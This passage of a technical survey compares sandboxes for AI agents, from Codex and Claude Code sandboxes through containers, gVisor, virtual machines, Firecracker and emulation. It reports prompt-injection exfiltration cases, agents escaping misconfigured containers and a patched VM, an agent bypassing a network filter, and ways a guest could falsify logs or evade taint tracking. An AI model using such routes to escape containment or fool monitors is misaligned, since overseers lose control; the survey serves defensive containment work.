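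OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar design. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes a Linux version built from Landlock and seccomp. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Codex used bubblewrap where possible and Landlock otherwise. Users can cut off the network, send all traffic through a proxy or leave the network open. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI allows connections to expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

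Windows offered no ready-made equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap, so OpenAI built its own sandbox for Codex. InfoQ (2026) reports that Codex now creates separate Windows accounts for its commands, including one for offline and one for online use, and controls their network access with firewall rules. It also restricts the commands' access tokens, a technique Chrome uses too.

| | Windows | Linux | macOS |
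|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's renderers | Restricted token, job object, separate desktop, integrity level | Namespaces and seccomp | Seatbelt |
| Claude Code's shell commands | No sandbox, except inside Windows's Linux subsystem | Bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter | Seatbelt |
| Codex's commands | Separate accounts, restricted tokens, firewall rules | Bubblewrap and seccomp, or Landlock | Seatbelt |

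### What the local sandboxes leave open

Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands, according to Anthropic's documentation. The tools that read and edit files run outside it, as do any local services the user has connected through the Model Context Protocol. The sandbox is off by default, whereas Codex applies its sandbox automatically in its default mode. If Claude Code's sandbox is turned on but cannot start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can propose running it outside, usually subject to approval.

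Sandboxed commands can read nearly the whole disk by default, including files that hold passwords and keys, so users have to list the files they want to protect. The risk depends on what data can leave the machine. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and in 24 of 25 runs Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. The request came from the user, so the model had no obvious reason to refuse. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outbound network traffic would have stopped it.

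Egress limits based on domain names also have gaps. Unless the user turns on an experimental feature, Claude Code's proxy can identify only the host a program contacts, because the traffic is encrypted. Docker warns in its sandbox documentation that allowing a broad domain such as github.com gives an agent access to everything users have put there, and a way to send data out. Someone outside Anthropic found that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, upload the user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork cannot work without connecting to Anthropic, so that destination could not simply be blocked. Anthropic now treats allowing a domain as permission to use every function available there, and its proxy passes requests to Anthropic only if they carry the session's own credentials.

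The list can also miss a route. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) cites a September 2026 OpenAI report that a research agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot by a path the network filter did not cover. Ghosh's system gives the sandbox no network card and makes every connection from outside the sandbox, after checking the address.

Finally, the proxy is new code, and a bug in it can undo the protection that the rest of the sandbox provides. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug, since fixed, in which sandbox-runtime failed to enforce its network limits if the user had permitted no domains, which should have been the strictest setting. Anthropic reports that seccomp, gVisor and the hypervisors in its products have been dependable, and that the part that failed was a proxy it wrote itself. Developers who follow the 2017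 advice to adapt well-reviewed tools still have to write the code that joins them together.

### OS containers

An OS container combines the same kernel features as Chrome's Linux sandbox, but its purpose is to run almost any program. Docker, the most widely used system, starts from an image, a package with a program and all the files it needs. For a Python script, three features do most of the work:

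| Feature | Effect on the script |
|---|---|
| Namespaces | It sees the image's files instead of the host's, only the processes in its own OS container, and a virtual network card. |
| Control groups | The kernel limits how much memory and processor time it can use, and how many processes it can start, if the operator has set limits. |
| Seccomp profile | The kernel refuses several dozen system calls that ordinary programs rarely need, such as those that load new code into the kernel. |

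Docker also removes many of the usual powers of the administrator account inside the OS container. Control groups can stop an endless loop from slowing down the whole machine, which seccomp and namespaces can't do.

Like other process sandboxes, OS containers run ordinary tools at nearly full speed, and a container image gives every test the same starting files. But the default seccomp profile has to suit thousands of programs, so it permits most system calls, whereas Chrome's developers can write a filter for one program they know well. All OS containers on a host share its kernel, so a kernel bug affects every one of them, as Ghosh notes.

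Careless configuration is a more common problem than kernel bugs. The University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that AI models often escaped misconfigured OS containers.

The defence is mostly routine administration. Docker has a "privileged" mode, for special tasks such as managing hardware, which switches off most of the protection described above. An agent's OS container should never run in this mode. It also should not have access to the socket that administrators use to control Docker, because that socket controls a service that normally runs with full rights on the host. Operators also need to promptly install updates for the kernel and the software that starts OS containers.

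These settings often appear for innocent reasons. A developer who wants an agent to build its own images may expose the control socket because that is the quickest way to make it work. An automatic check before each run can catch this and is more reliable than asking people to remember to look. AISI put each OS container in its benchmark inside a hardened virtual machine, so that a mistake in the container would not expose real systems.

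### One system call through gVisor

Even a correctly configured container shares the host's kernel. gVisor, which Google released in 2018, keeps the convenience of OS containers but puts a second kernel, called the Sentry, between the program and the host. The Sentry runs as an ordinary program, without the processor's privileged mode, and implements Linux's system calls itself in Go, a memory-safe language.

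Suppose the Python script opens `table.csv`:

1. Python makes the system call `openat`. In gVisor's usual configuration, a seccomp filter returns the trap verdict, so the host's kernel skips the call and control passes to gVisor.
2. The Sentry copies the file's name out of the script's memory and looks it up in its own record of the OS container's files. It works from this copy, which prevents the race that defeated systrace.
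3. The table is on the host's disk, so the Sentry obtains access to it from the host, within limits set when the OS container started.
4. The Sentry gives Python a number for the open file. When Python later makes a `read` call, the Sentry fetches the data and copies them into the script's memory.

If the script tries to open the user's private key, the lookup in the second step fails because the Sentry's record contains no such file, and the host's kernel never handles the path.

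The Sentry can handle many calls without calling the host's kernel. For example, it can report a process number or pass data between two programs in the OS container, and it has its own networking code. When it does need the host, its own seccomp filter limits it to a few dozen system calls. If an attacker knows a bug in Linux's code for a rarely used call, the script usually can't trigger it, because the call ends in the Sentry, which has different code. To reach the host, the attacker would normally need a flaw in the Sentry and then another in the small part of the host's kernel that the Sentry can still use. The host's kernel therefore remains in the trusted computing base, but much less of it is in the attack surface.

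The detour slows programs down. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a security design that uses gVisor for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to reply, so one new connection per reply adds at most about 1%. Reading files from start to end took roughly 20–40% longer. That hardly affected these agents, which spend most of their time waiting for the model, but a job that reads data for ten hours would need twelve to fourteen. These figures come from one company and one kind of work, and a controlled benchmark could give different ones. Compiling a large program would probably slow down more than a chat with a model, because it opens thousands of small files.

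gVisor also has to imitate Linux closely enough for programs not to notice the difference, and it does not support every system call or option. Most Python scripts run unchanged, but a tool that depends on an unusual kernel feature may fail.

Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs in its chat service, claude.ai. Many customers' code runs on the company's servers, and each session's files are deleted when it ends. A local coding agent faces a different risk because it shares the machine with only one user. *Sandboxing and AI* (akingscote, 2026), a security engineer's survey, says ready-made sandboxes may be enough for local coding agents but are not enough for tests of hacking ability. For those tests, it favours gVisor inside several other layers, with monitoring throughout. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers to run agents' work in isolated machines, such as virtual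 machines. The main alternative to gVisor is a microVM, which runs its own Linux kernel and relies on the processor to isolate that kernel from the host.

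## Virtual machines: VirtualBox, QEMU with KVM, and microVMs

gVisor imitates a Linux kernel in software, whereas a virtual machine runs a real one. A hypervisor is the software that creates virtual machines and keeps them apart.

An attacker who exploits a bug in the guest's kernel gains control of the guest, which holds only what the operator put there. To reach the host, the attacker then needs another flaw, in the hypervisor or the hardware.

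### Popek and Goldberg's condition

A kernel normally controls the whole machine. A guest's kernel has to work as if it did, without being given that control. The oldest solution is to run it in the processor's unprivileged mode. When it attempts a privileged operation, the processor traps, meaning it stops the guest and jumps to the hypervisor. For example, if the guest's kernel tries to switch off interrupts, the hypervisor records that they are off for this guest but leaves the physical machine's interrupts on.

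In 1974 Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg showed that a processor can support virtual machines if all its sensitive instructions are privileged. The Cooperative Computing Lab's *The Virtualization Theorem Ignored for Three Decades* defines a sensitive instruction as one that reads or changes state belonging to the kernel, such as the processor's mode. A privileged instruction is one that traps when a program runs it in unprivileged mode.

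Popek and Goldberg required three things of a hypervisor. Programs must behave as they would on a real machine, apart from timing and the amount of memory available. Harmless instructions must run directly on the processor, which rules out software that imitates every instruction. The guest must not be able to use memory that the hypervisor has not assigned to it.

A single instruction that fails to trap can break the scheme. The x86 processors in PCs had one that loads several settings at once, including the one for interrupts. In unprivileged mode, it left the interrupt setting unchanged and didn't trap. A guest kernel that tried to turn interrupts off this way would continue as if they were off, and the hypervisor wouldn't be alerted. Early hypervisors for PCs therefore had to rewrite parts of the guest's code as it ran. Intel and AMD added hardware support for virtual machines in 2005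 and 2006.

### Guest mode, exits and second-level page tables

With this support, the processor has a host mode and a guest mode, each with its own privileged and unprivileged levels. The guest's kernel can run at the privileged level it was written for, and the hypervisor chooses which actions interrupt it:

1. The hypervisor loads the guest's registers and switches the processor to guest mode.
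2. The guest's code runs directly on the processor. The Python script's system calls go to the guest's kernel without involving the host.
3. The guest's kernel does something on the hypervisor's list, such as halting the processor because it has no work. The processor saves the guest's registers, records the reason and returns to host mode. This switch is called an exit.
4. The hypervisor reads the reason and responds. After a halt, it lets other programs use the processor until an interrupt arrives for the guest.

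Memory has a separate safeguard. Kernels divide memory into pages, usually of 4 kilobytes, and the processor finds each page through a page table. In a virtual machine, the processor uses two sets of tables. Suppose the script reads its page 5. The guest's own table translates this to page 40 of what the guest treats as physical memory, and the hypervisor's second-level table translates page 40 to page 9,120 of the real memory.

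The guest's kernel can write any page number into its own page table. If the second-level table has no entry for that number, the processor exits to the hypervisor. The guest cannot address the memory of the host or of another guest, because the hypervisor never enters those pages in the second-level table.

The double translation slows memory access somewhat. With the usual four-level tables, an ordinary lookup reads four entries. In a guest, each of those entries takes four second-level reads to find and one more to read, for a total of 20, and translating the final address takes another four. The processor caches recent translations, so most memory accesses avoid these 24 reads, but programs that access scattered addresses across a large memory run more slowly.

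### One disk write

The processor can run the guest's code and translate its addresses, but it doesn't provide a disk. Software on the host has to supply a virtual one. Many hypervisors use virtio, a standard for devices that exist only in software. When the script saves `results.csv`, the data take this route:

1. The guest's kernel works out which numbered blocks of its disk the file will occupy.
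2. The guest's disk driver puts a request in a queue in the guest's memory. It gives the starting block, the length and the location of the data.
3. The driver writes to an address reserved for the virtual disk, which causes an exit.
4. The host's kernel passes the notification to the process that provides the disk.
5. The device code in that process copies the request and checks that the data lie in the guest's memory and the blocks lie on the guest's disk. It then makes an ordinary `write` system call on the host file that stores the disk's contents.
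6. The host's kernel writes to the real disk. The device code marks the request as complete, and the guest receives a virtual interrupt.

The fifth step is the dangerous one, because code with access to the host interprets data the guest has written. That code must copy the request before checking it, to avoid the race condition that defeated systrace.

### VirtualBox and QEMU with KVM

QEMU and KVM divide this work. KVM, part of the Linux kernel since 2007, switches between the two modes, maintains the second-level tables and handles frequent events such as timer interrupts. QEMU runs as an ordinary process, one for each virtual machine, that sets up the guest's memory and provides most of its devices. It can also act as an instruction-level emulator, imitating a processor without needing hardware support.

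VirtualBox, Oracle's hypervisor for desktop computers, usually loads its own driver into the host's kernel on Windows and Linux. A user process provides most devices, but parts of some devices run in the driver for speed. A bug in those parts exposes the host's kernel directly, whereas a bug in QEMU's device code first gives the attacker control of an ordinary process. QEMU's users lose some of this protection if they move network traffic into the kernel, also for speed.

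Amazon's engineers compared QEMU with their own replacement for it. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020), in *Firecracker*, give the code sizes and the last two device lists in this table:

| | VirtualBox | QEMU with KVM | Firecracker with KVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the host's kernel | VirtualBox's driver, with parts of some devices | KVM, about 120,000 lines | KVM |
| In a user process | Most devices and the display | QEMU, over 1.4 million lines | Firecracker, about 50,000 lines |
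| Virtual devices | Disks, network, graphics, sound, USB, and links for shared folders and the clipboard | More than 40, including USB, video and audio | Disk, network, serial port and part of a keyboard controller |

### Why device code has more flaws

The processor boundary gives a guest a limited set of operations, but device code has to handle whatever the guest sends, in any order, and often emulates decades-old hardware. Most of QEMU's device code is also written in C, which is not memory-safe. For example, VENOM, a 2015 flaw in QEMU's virtual floppy disk controller, affected several products that had reused the code, even though few users still needed a floppy drive. Babcock and colleagues warned in 2016 that leading products, including VMware and VirtualBox, still had flaws that let a guest attack its host.

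A successful attack on QEMU also exposes much of the host. According to a study that Agache and colleagues cite, QEMU can require up to 270 different system calls, more than any other package in the Ubuntu release the study examined. A seccomp filter must therefore allow many system calls for all of QEMU's features to work.

Code closer to the processor has flaws too, especially where it is complicated. Nested virtualization, which runs one virtual machine inside another, requires the hypervisor to imitate the processor's support for virtual machines. *NecoFuzz* (2025), which describes a tool for testing this code, cites at least nine published flaws from 2017 to 2024. Such flaws matter to AI developers who rent an ordinary cloud machine and start virtual machines inside it. Amazon avoids the problem in its own service by running Firecracker directly on physical servers.

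Data can leak between guests even without a bug in the hypervisor, because guests on the same server share processor hardware. Agache and colleagues recommend turning off the feature that runs two programs on one core at once and preventing guests from sharing identical memory pages. Firecracker does not address covert channels that use power or temperature, so those require the same physical measures as an air gap.

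### Firecracker

Amazon built Firecracker for Lambda, a service that runs short programs for its customers. Lambda originally used OS containers to separate programs belonging to the same customer, and virtual machines to separate customers from each other. Amazon wanted to give each program its own virtual machine and run thousands of them on one server. Firecracker does this with microVMs, which have only a few virtual devices so that they start fast and expose little to attack.

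Firecracker's engineers kept KVM and replaced QEMU. Its serial port takes about 250 lines of code, its keyboard controller fewer than 50, and its virtual disk around 1,400. Firecracker has no sound, graphics or USB, cannot start Windows without major changes, and cannot move a running guest to another server. It also gives the guest numbered disk blocks instead of a folder on the host, which keeps much of the host's large body of code for handling files and folders out of the guest's reach.

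The engineers wrote Firecracker in Rust, a memory-safe language. A launcher called the jailer sandboxes the Firecracker process before the guest starts, so an attacker who takes over that process from the guest would still have to break out of the sandbox. The jailer restricts the process to a folder with only the files this microVM needs, gives it separate process and network namespaces, and removes its privileges. It also installs a seccomp filter that permits 24 system calls, each with limits on its arguments, and 30 device-control operations.

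KVM and the host's kernel remain in the trusted computing base. Firecracker relies on Linux to schedule guests, manage memory and write to disk. Its designers accepted a larger trusted computing base in return for code already tested by years of heavy use.

The device list has grown since 2020. *github firecracker-microvm/firecracker v1.14.0* lists a new kind of storage device and a way to give a running guest more memory. *github firecracker-microvm/firecracker v1.16.0* lists a preview feature for attaching devices to a running microVM over PCI, a standard device connection that the 2020 version left out. Debian's *CVE-2026-5747* describes a memory error in Firecracker's PCI support that could let an administrator in the guest crash Firecracker or, under further conditions, possibly run code on the host. Firecracker's use of Rust evidently didn't prevent this error, which versions 1.14.4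 and 1.15.1 fixed.

### Start-up time, memory and throughput

Agache and colleagues tested Firecracker on a server with 48 processor cores, alongside QEMU and Cloud Hypervisor, a related program that shares some of Firecracker's code:

| | Firecracker | Cloud Hypervisor | QEMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra memory per virtual machine | About 3 MB | About 13 MB | About 131 MB |
| Time to start the guest's kernel | About half of QEMU's, if configured in advance | About half of QEMU's | Slowest of the three |
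| Data received over one network connection, per second | 15.6 gigabits | 23.1 gigabits | 23.8 gigabits |

A thousand sandboxes would need about 3 gigabytes of extra memory with Firecracker and 131 gigabytes with QEMU, a third of this server's total. Firecracker started running a customer's code in less than 125 milliseconds and could create up to 150 microVMs per second on one host. The guest's own software can easily outweigh these savings. Ubuntu's standard kernel took 900 milliseconds longer to start than a stripped-down one, partly because it waited for old devices that Firecracker doesn't have.

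A start-up time of 125 milliseconds was too slow for some Lambda requests, so Amazon keeps a few microVMs running in reserve. The number needed is the rate of new requests multiplied by the start-up time. At 80 new sandboxes per second, that is 80 × 0.125, or 10. Most agents don't need a reserve, because they wait much longer for the model to respond.

Disk access was Firecracker's weak point. Firecracker handled requests one at a time and managed about 13,000 small reads per second, although the hardware could handle more than 340,000. A build that made 130,000 such reads would spend ten seconds on them instead of less than half a second. The 2020 version also didn't make sure writes had reached the physical disk, so a power failure could lose data the guest had already saved. The designers expected to fix both problems.

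*Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) compared Firecracker with QEMU by running two unikernels, which are programs built together with only the operating-system functions they need. Firecracker started them 2.2 and 1.5 times as fast as QEMU but took 3.8 and 29 times as long to shut them down. Firecracker used 18% and 5% less energy than QEMU over the whole cycle. A laboratory that creates a new sandbox for every test should therefore measure shutdown as well as start-up.

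*Offering Microsecond-Scale Cross-VM Core Elasticity on Colocated Lightweight Virtual Machines* (2026) measured about 2.5 megabytes of memory overhead for a small unikernel on Firecracker, much less than for an ordinary microVM. This suggests that the guest's Linux kernel now accounts for much of a microVM's memory overhead. *Nanvix* (2026) replaces Linux with a smaller system and needs about a tenth of the memory of a Linux microVM for the same application. Agents can rarely benefit from these savings, because their compilers and package managers are built for ordinary Linux.

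Separate kernels also reduce interference between neighbours. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran one memory-intensive program for 80 minutes and added a competing program every ten minutes. The program slowed down when it ran directly on the host or in gVisor, because the programs competed for the same lock in the host's memory system. In Firecracker it took longer at first, while the guest obtained its memory from the host, but after that the neighbours had no effect. Guests rarely use the host's lock, which also makes it a poorer covert channel of the kind Lampson described.

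### Snapshots and ordinary software

A snapshot is a saved copy of a virtual machine's memory, processor registers, virtual devices and disk. A tester can prepare a guest with its packages installed and its services running, save it once, and start every test from that copy. Anything an agent changes in the guest disappears at the next restore. The tester has to take the snapshot before the agent runs, because a later one would include the agent's changes.

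When a tester restores a virtual machine, its memory and files must come from the same moment. If the tester restores only the memory, a program may continue writing to a file that no longer has the contents it expects. But saving everything each time is slow. A guest with 8 gigabytes of memory takes four seconds to save to a disk that writes 2 gigabytes per second. *DeltaBox* (2026) reduces the delay to milliseconds by saving only changes to the agent's processes and files inside a Firecracker microVM. An agent can then try one solution, return to an earlier point and try another.

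A restored guest may also run slowly at first, because Firecracker can resume it before all its memory is loaded and fetch each page on first use. *Aquifer* (2026) preloads the pages the guest is likely to need. In a test that restored 32 copies at once, this cut the total run time to less than half of Firecracker's.

Copies of one snapshot also start with the same random-number state. This can help a tester repeat an experiment, though the clock and the order in which threads run can still differ between runs. It also means that two copies may generate the same encryption key unless the guest reseeds its random-number generator first.

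Restoring a snapshot does not restore the physical machine's firmware. This doesn't matter as long as the guest cannot change the firmware, and Babcock and colleagues noted in 2016 that virtual machines can block the low-level access it would need to do so. That protection weakens if the operator gives the guest direct control of a real device, as work on graphics processors often requires, and it fails if the guest takes over the host. In either case, the physical machine may still be compromised after the guest is restored.

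Virtual machines suit coding agents well for tasks that don't need special hardware. An agent can have administrator rights in the guest, install packages, compile programs and even start its own OS containers. Agache and colleagues found no software that failed in a microVM except programs with specific hardware requirements. This compatibility is a clear advantage over strict seccomp filters and WebAssembly.

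### SideKernel and Tracekit Box

Two designs from October 2026 use microVMs for agents and differ mainly in how work gets in and out. SideKernel, by Prasakis, runs Claude Code in a Linux microVM on a Mac, using Apple's built-in support for virtual machines, and is meant to be convenient enough for developers to use every day. The folder where the developer starts SideKernel appears in the microVM automatically, and changes go straight back to the Mac. Files from elsewhere enter only after the user approves them on the Mac.

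A small proxy on the Mac adds Claude's credentials to requests after they leave the guest, so the agent doesn't have them, except briefly if the user first logs in inside the sandbox. The user can block all network traffic except the connection to Claude, but cannot yet make exceptions for other sites.

Prasakis accepts that the agent can read, change or delete anything in the shared folder. Any network service the agent starts, including a malicious one, automatically becomes available on the Mac. A `save` command keeps installed packages and settings for later sandboxes, but it also keeps unwanted changes, so those sandboxes don't start fully clean. In tests of 23 convenience features, SideKernel and Docker's product each passed 19. Prasakis designed and scored the tests, and SideKernel has had no formal security review.

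Tracekit Box, by Ghosh, is stricter. It creates a Firecracker microVM for each job and gives it a copy of the project instead of the folder itself, without the Git history or files that usually contain credentials. Suppose the agent's job is to fix a failing test:

1. The operator starts a command in the guest. A separate program called the signer, which the agent cannot reach, must approve the command first and adds a signed entry to a log.
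2. The agent needs an access key for GitHub. The guest contains only a placeholder, and a proxy on the host replaces it with the real key in requests to GitHub.
3. The agent contacts a site that is not on the allow-list. The connection waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it.
4. The job ends, and the agent's changes leave the guest as a patch, which is a list of edits. The signer decides on each file before the host changes anything, and files that control later automation need the operator's explicit consent.

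If the signer stops responding, no further commands or connections can start. Afterwards, anyone can check that nobody has altered the log. But the log doesn't cover what happens inside the guest, and Tracekit Box doesn't evaluate what the agent sends to a permitted site.

Ghosh's 13 end-to-end checks all passed. Automated tests with malformed input found nine flaws, including one that could have sent a real key to the wrong site, and all have been fixed. No capable agent has yet tried to break out. The first version runs Firecracker without its jailer and cannot use snapshots. The system has about 25,600 lines of its own code, half as many as Firecracker, and much of that code is in the trusted computing base. Anthropic's experience with a faulty proxy is a reason to examine it as closely as the hypervisor.

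### When an ordinary virtual machine is not enough

In August 2026, the security company Trail of Bits reported in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* that an ordinary, patched virtual machine had failed to contain OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber in its test. Schneier (2026) concluded in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that relying on a virtual machine for this "won't work".

One defense is to expose fewer devices. The same model did not escape from Firecracker, which exposes few devices, although the tester thought it might have with more time. A single tester's experiment is weak evidence of how long Firecracker would last, but it supports keeping the device list short. Trail of Bits warns that even a virtual display adds attack surface. Operators who need QEMU can remove the display, sound and USB, though they will still have far more code to protect than Firecracker's users.

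Faster patching closes known flaws before an agent can use them. Trail of Bits now considers rapid updates a requirement, because distributions that favour stability can take too long to deliver fixes. For Lambda, Amazon replaces a server's entire software image instead of updating packages one by one, then checks that the fix has reached every server. Lambda sandboxes last at most 12 hours.

Patches cannot remove flaws that nobody has found, so the host needs other defenses too. The jailer limits what a hijacked Firecracker process can do. Trail of Bits also recommends restricting network access and credentials, keeping logs and actively monitoring the agent. If operators limit the length of each run and start each one from a clean guest, an agent has less time to search for a flaw and cannot leave half-finished work in the guest for its next attempt.

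## Instruction-level emulation

An instruction-level emulator is a program that carries out every guest instruction itself, whereas a virtual machine runs most of them directly on the physical processor. The guest's processor exists only as data in the emulator's memory, so software for one type of processor can run on another, and an analyst can inspect the guest between any two instructions.

When the Python script opens `table.csv` in an emulated machine, its system call goes to the guest's own kernel, as in a virtual machine. But the emulator also carries out the kernel's instructions, including those in the driver for the virtual disk.

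The simplest kind of emulator is an interpreter, such as Bochs, which emulates a complete PC. *Unveiling Dynamic Binary Instrumentation Techniques* (Llorente-Vazquez, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues, 2025) describes an interpreter as one big loop that copies a processor's working cycle. The loop fetches an instruction from the guest's memory, decodes it, fetches the values it needs, performs the operation and writes back the result. A plain interpreter decodes an instruction again every time the guest program repeats it.

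QEMU translates guest code into the host processor's instructions and keeps the translation for reuse. In *QEMU, a Fast and Portable Dynamic Translator*, Bellard (2005) reported that QEMU emulated a complete machine about 30 times faster than Bochs.

### One block of guest code in QEMU

Bellard's example is a PowerPC instruction that subtracts 16 from the register r1. The host is an x86 PC, which cannot run the instruction directly.

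```text
Guest code         addi r1, r1, -16         r1 = r1 - 16

Micro-operations   copy r1 into T0
                   add -16 to T0
                   copy T0 back into r1

Host code          mov 0x4(%ebp), %ebx      load r1 from memory
                   add $0xfffffff0, %ebx    subtract 16
                   mov %ebx, 0x4(%ebp)      store r1 in memory
```

1. QEMU decodes the instruction and splits it into micro-operations, which are simpler steps that use a temporary value, T0. A few hundred micro-operations can express all the guest's instructions.
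2. It turns each micro-operation into host code. In 2005 it copied short pieces of machine code that a C compiler had produced in advance and filled in constants such as -16. Current versions generate the code with a component called the Tiny Code Generator (TCG).
3. It continues until the guest code reaches a jump, then stores the whole translated block in a cache.
4. The host's processor runs the block. The guest's r1 is just four bytes in QEMU's memory. Adding the hexadecimal number FFFFFFF0 in 32-bit arithmetic is the same as subtracting 16.
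5. The next time the guest reaches this code, QEMU finds the block in the cache and runs it without translating it again.

QEMU can also patch a block so that it jumps straight to the next one. According to QEMU's *Translator Internals*, it does this for direct jumps only within one page of memory, because the guest's kernel may change what other pages contain. If a guest program rewrites its own code, QEMU discards the old translation.

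QEMU translates the guest's addresses in software every time the guest reads or writes memory, and it caches recent results. In 2005, this translation roughly halved QEMU's speed. If an address belongs to a virtual device, QEMU calls the code that imitates the device.

### QEMU's two roles

With KVM, QEMU mainly provides a virtual machine's devices, and the physical processor runs the guest's code. QEMU can also act as a full emulator, using TCG to imitate the processor as well. The two set-ups are easy to confuse because the commands that start them are almost the same. QEMU normally uses TCG unless the operator requests KVM or another accelerator, so a tester who forgets that option gets an emulator instead of a hardware-assisted virtual machine.

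The mistake matters because QEMU's developers defend only one of these roles against hostile guests. Under QEMU's security policy, that protection applies only to guests that run with a hardware accelerator on one of a short list of virtual machine types. Users of any other configuration "must not rely on QEMU to provide guest isolation or any security guarantees".

In a note on a change to QEMU's security policy, *docs/system/security*, developers explain that much of the code is old and was written without malicious guests in mind, and that the project lacks the resources to audit and defend it. Because of the policy, QEMU's *Security Process* tells maintainers to move reports about emulation to the public bug tracker immediately, so an attacker may be able to read about a flaw before anyone has fixed it.

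Operators can guard against accidentally choosing the wrong role by setting QEMU to reject any component its developers have not marked as secure, both at start-up and when somebody changes the machine while it runs. By default, QEMU accepts all components.

Emulation gives QEMU more control over the guest than virtualization does, but it is less trusted because TCG has to get every instruction and memory access right, and its output runs inside the QEMU process, next to QEMU's own data. In a virtual machine, the processor's second-level page tables keep the guest out of that data, while an emulator relies on software alone. A translation error could therefore let the guest write where it shouldn't, as a compiler bug did in Wasmtime. Bellard mentioned an early memory mode, already deprecated in 2005, in which the guest's operating system could access QEMU's own memory. An emulator also still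 has the virtual devices, where many of QEMU's flaws have been.

Emulation does help confinement in one way, by taking KVM out of the attack surface. A guest that exploits a flaw in TCG gains control of an ordinary process instead of the host's kernel. A small emulator written in a memory-safe language might therefore confine programs well, but QEMU is large and mostly not memory-safe. Anyone who uses its emulator for hostile code should put the whole QEMU process in another sandbox and leave semihosting off. This debugging feature, available for some emulated processors, lets a guest program use the host's files, and QEMU's *Emulation* warns that it bypasses any isolation between guest and host.

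### Inspection and taint tracking

The better reason to use an emulator is that it can record what the guest does. QEMU plugins can observe every instruction and memory access, but cannot change the guest. One plugin lists each instruction with the memory addresses it used. Another stops the machine when the guest reaches a chosen address, which closely matches the tripwire that Babcock and colleagues wanted in 2016. A program in the guest can't remove either plugin without first breaking out of the emulator.

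The size of a complete instruction log is a problem. In an example in QEMU's documentation, a small checksum test program executes about 158 million instructions and accesses memory about 80 million times. At 50 bytes per instruction, the log would take up nearly 8 gigabytes.

The log is also hard to interpret. The emulator handles registers and numbered pages of memory, while an investigator wants to know which program changed which file. Llorente-Vazquez and colleagues call this the semantic gap. Analysis tools bridge it by finding the guest kernel's lists of processes and files in memory. An AI that had taken over that kernel could therefore falsify the lists, although the emulator would still record the instructions correctly.

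If the guest contains a model, the log records the model's multiplications but not what they mean. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues distinguished technical tripwires, which monitor how a program runs, from semantic tripwires, which monitor an AI's thoughts or plans. Emulation helps mainly with technical tripwires.

Taint tracking follows a piece of data through a program. For example, a tester can use it to check whether a script sends out a secret key stored in the guest. The tool marks every byte of the key, then marks the result of any instruction that has a marked input.

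1. The script loads a byte of the key into a register, and the tool marks the register.
2. The script adds 7 to disguise the byte. The result is still marked.
3. The script copies the result into a network message, and the tool marks that part of the message.
4. The guest passes the message to its virtual network card. The tool finds the mark and raises an alarm, although the original key appears nowhere in the message.

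A script can get around this rule by using the key only to make decisions. If it writes a 1 when a bit of the key is 1 and a 0 otherwise, it copies the bit without calculating anything from it. The tool could mark everything that depends on such a decision, but the marks would soon cover much of the guest's memory and cause constant false alarms. Taint tracking also misses covert channels such as the load on the machine.

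Agents add another gap because the model usually runs outside the emulator. If a script prints the key, the harness sends it to the model, which may include it in its next command. The tool then treats the key as new, unmarked text, so the harness would need to track secrets as well.

### Record and replay

An emulator can also repeat a run exactly. Most of what happens in a computer follows from its starting state, so QEMU doesn't need to save every instruction. According to QEMU's *Record/replay*, it saves only what it cannot recalculate:

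| Saved in the log | Recalculated during replay |
|---|---|
| Keyboard and mouse input | Instructions |
| Network packets | Contents of memory |
| Audio and serial port input | Reads from the virtual disk |
| Readings of the host's clock | Software interrupts |

QEMU counts instructions so that it can replay each saved event at exactly the right moment. If a network packet arrived after instruction 5,000,000, the replay delivers it at the same point. The packet comes from the log, and QEMU disconnects the guest from the real network during a replay, so investigators can rerun an attack without sending it to its target again.

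QEMU can also move backwards through a recording. It loads an earlier snapshot and runs forward to the instruction before the current one, because it cannot execute instructions in reverse.

Instruction-level emulation comes closer than any other category to the reproducible tests and trustworthy logs that Babcock and colleagues required. The log is on the host, where a program in the guest cannot edit it. A tester can record a run and add taint tracking later, and the program will behave as it did before because the plugins do not change the guest.

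Replaying a sandbox does not replay a model that runs elsewhere, and the same prompt may get a different reply later because companies change their hosted models. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for agents that saves the replies. One mode reruns the recorded command with the saved replies from the model and its connected services. An experimental mode substitutes a different reply to show what the agent would have done next. The recorder works at the level of the harness, so testers could combine it with an emulator, which reproduces what the agent's code did inside the guest.

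### V2E

The 2017 paper's example of emulation, V2E, runs a program on real hardware and emulates it only afterwards. Its designers wanted to analyse malware that stops working when it detects an emulator. In *V2E*, Yan, Jayachandra and colleagues (2012) collected 150 malware samples that all ran normally under KVM. Of these, 51 crashed or did nothing in Anubis and 14 did so in TEMU, two analysis systems that use emulation.

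V2E first runs the malware in a KVM virtual machine. It gives the malware a separate second-level page table from the rest of the guest. When the malware uses a page that is missing from its table, the processor exits to KVM, which saves the page in a log and adds it to the table. When the malware calls the guest's kernel, V2E pauses recording until the kernel returns control. A modified version of TEMU, which is built on QEMU, then replays the log.

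The difficulty is that an emulator never matches a real processor perfectly. Let S<sub>i</sub> be the contents of the program's registers and memory after step i, and I<sub>i</sub> any input from outside. The real processor follows a rule f, so that

S<sub>i</sub> = f(S<sub>i−1</sub>, I<sub>i−1</sub>).

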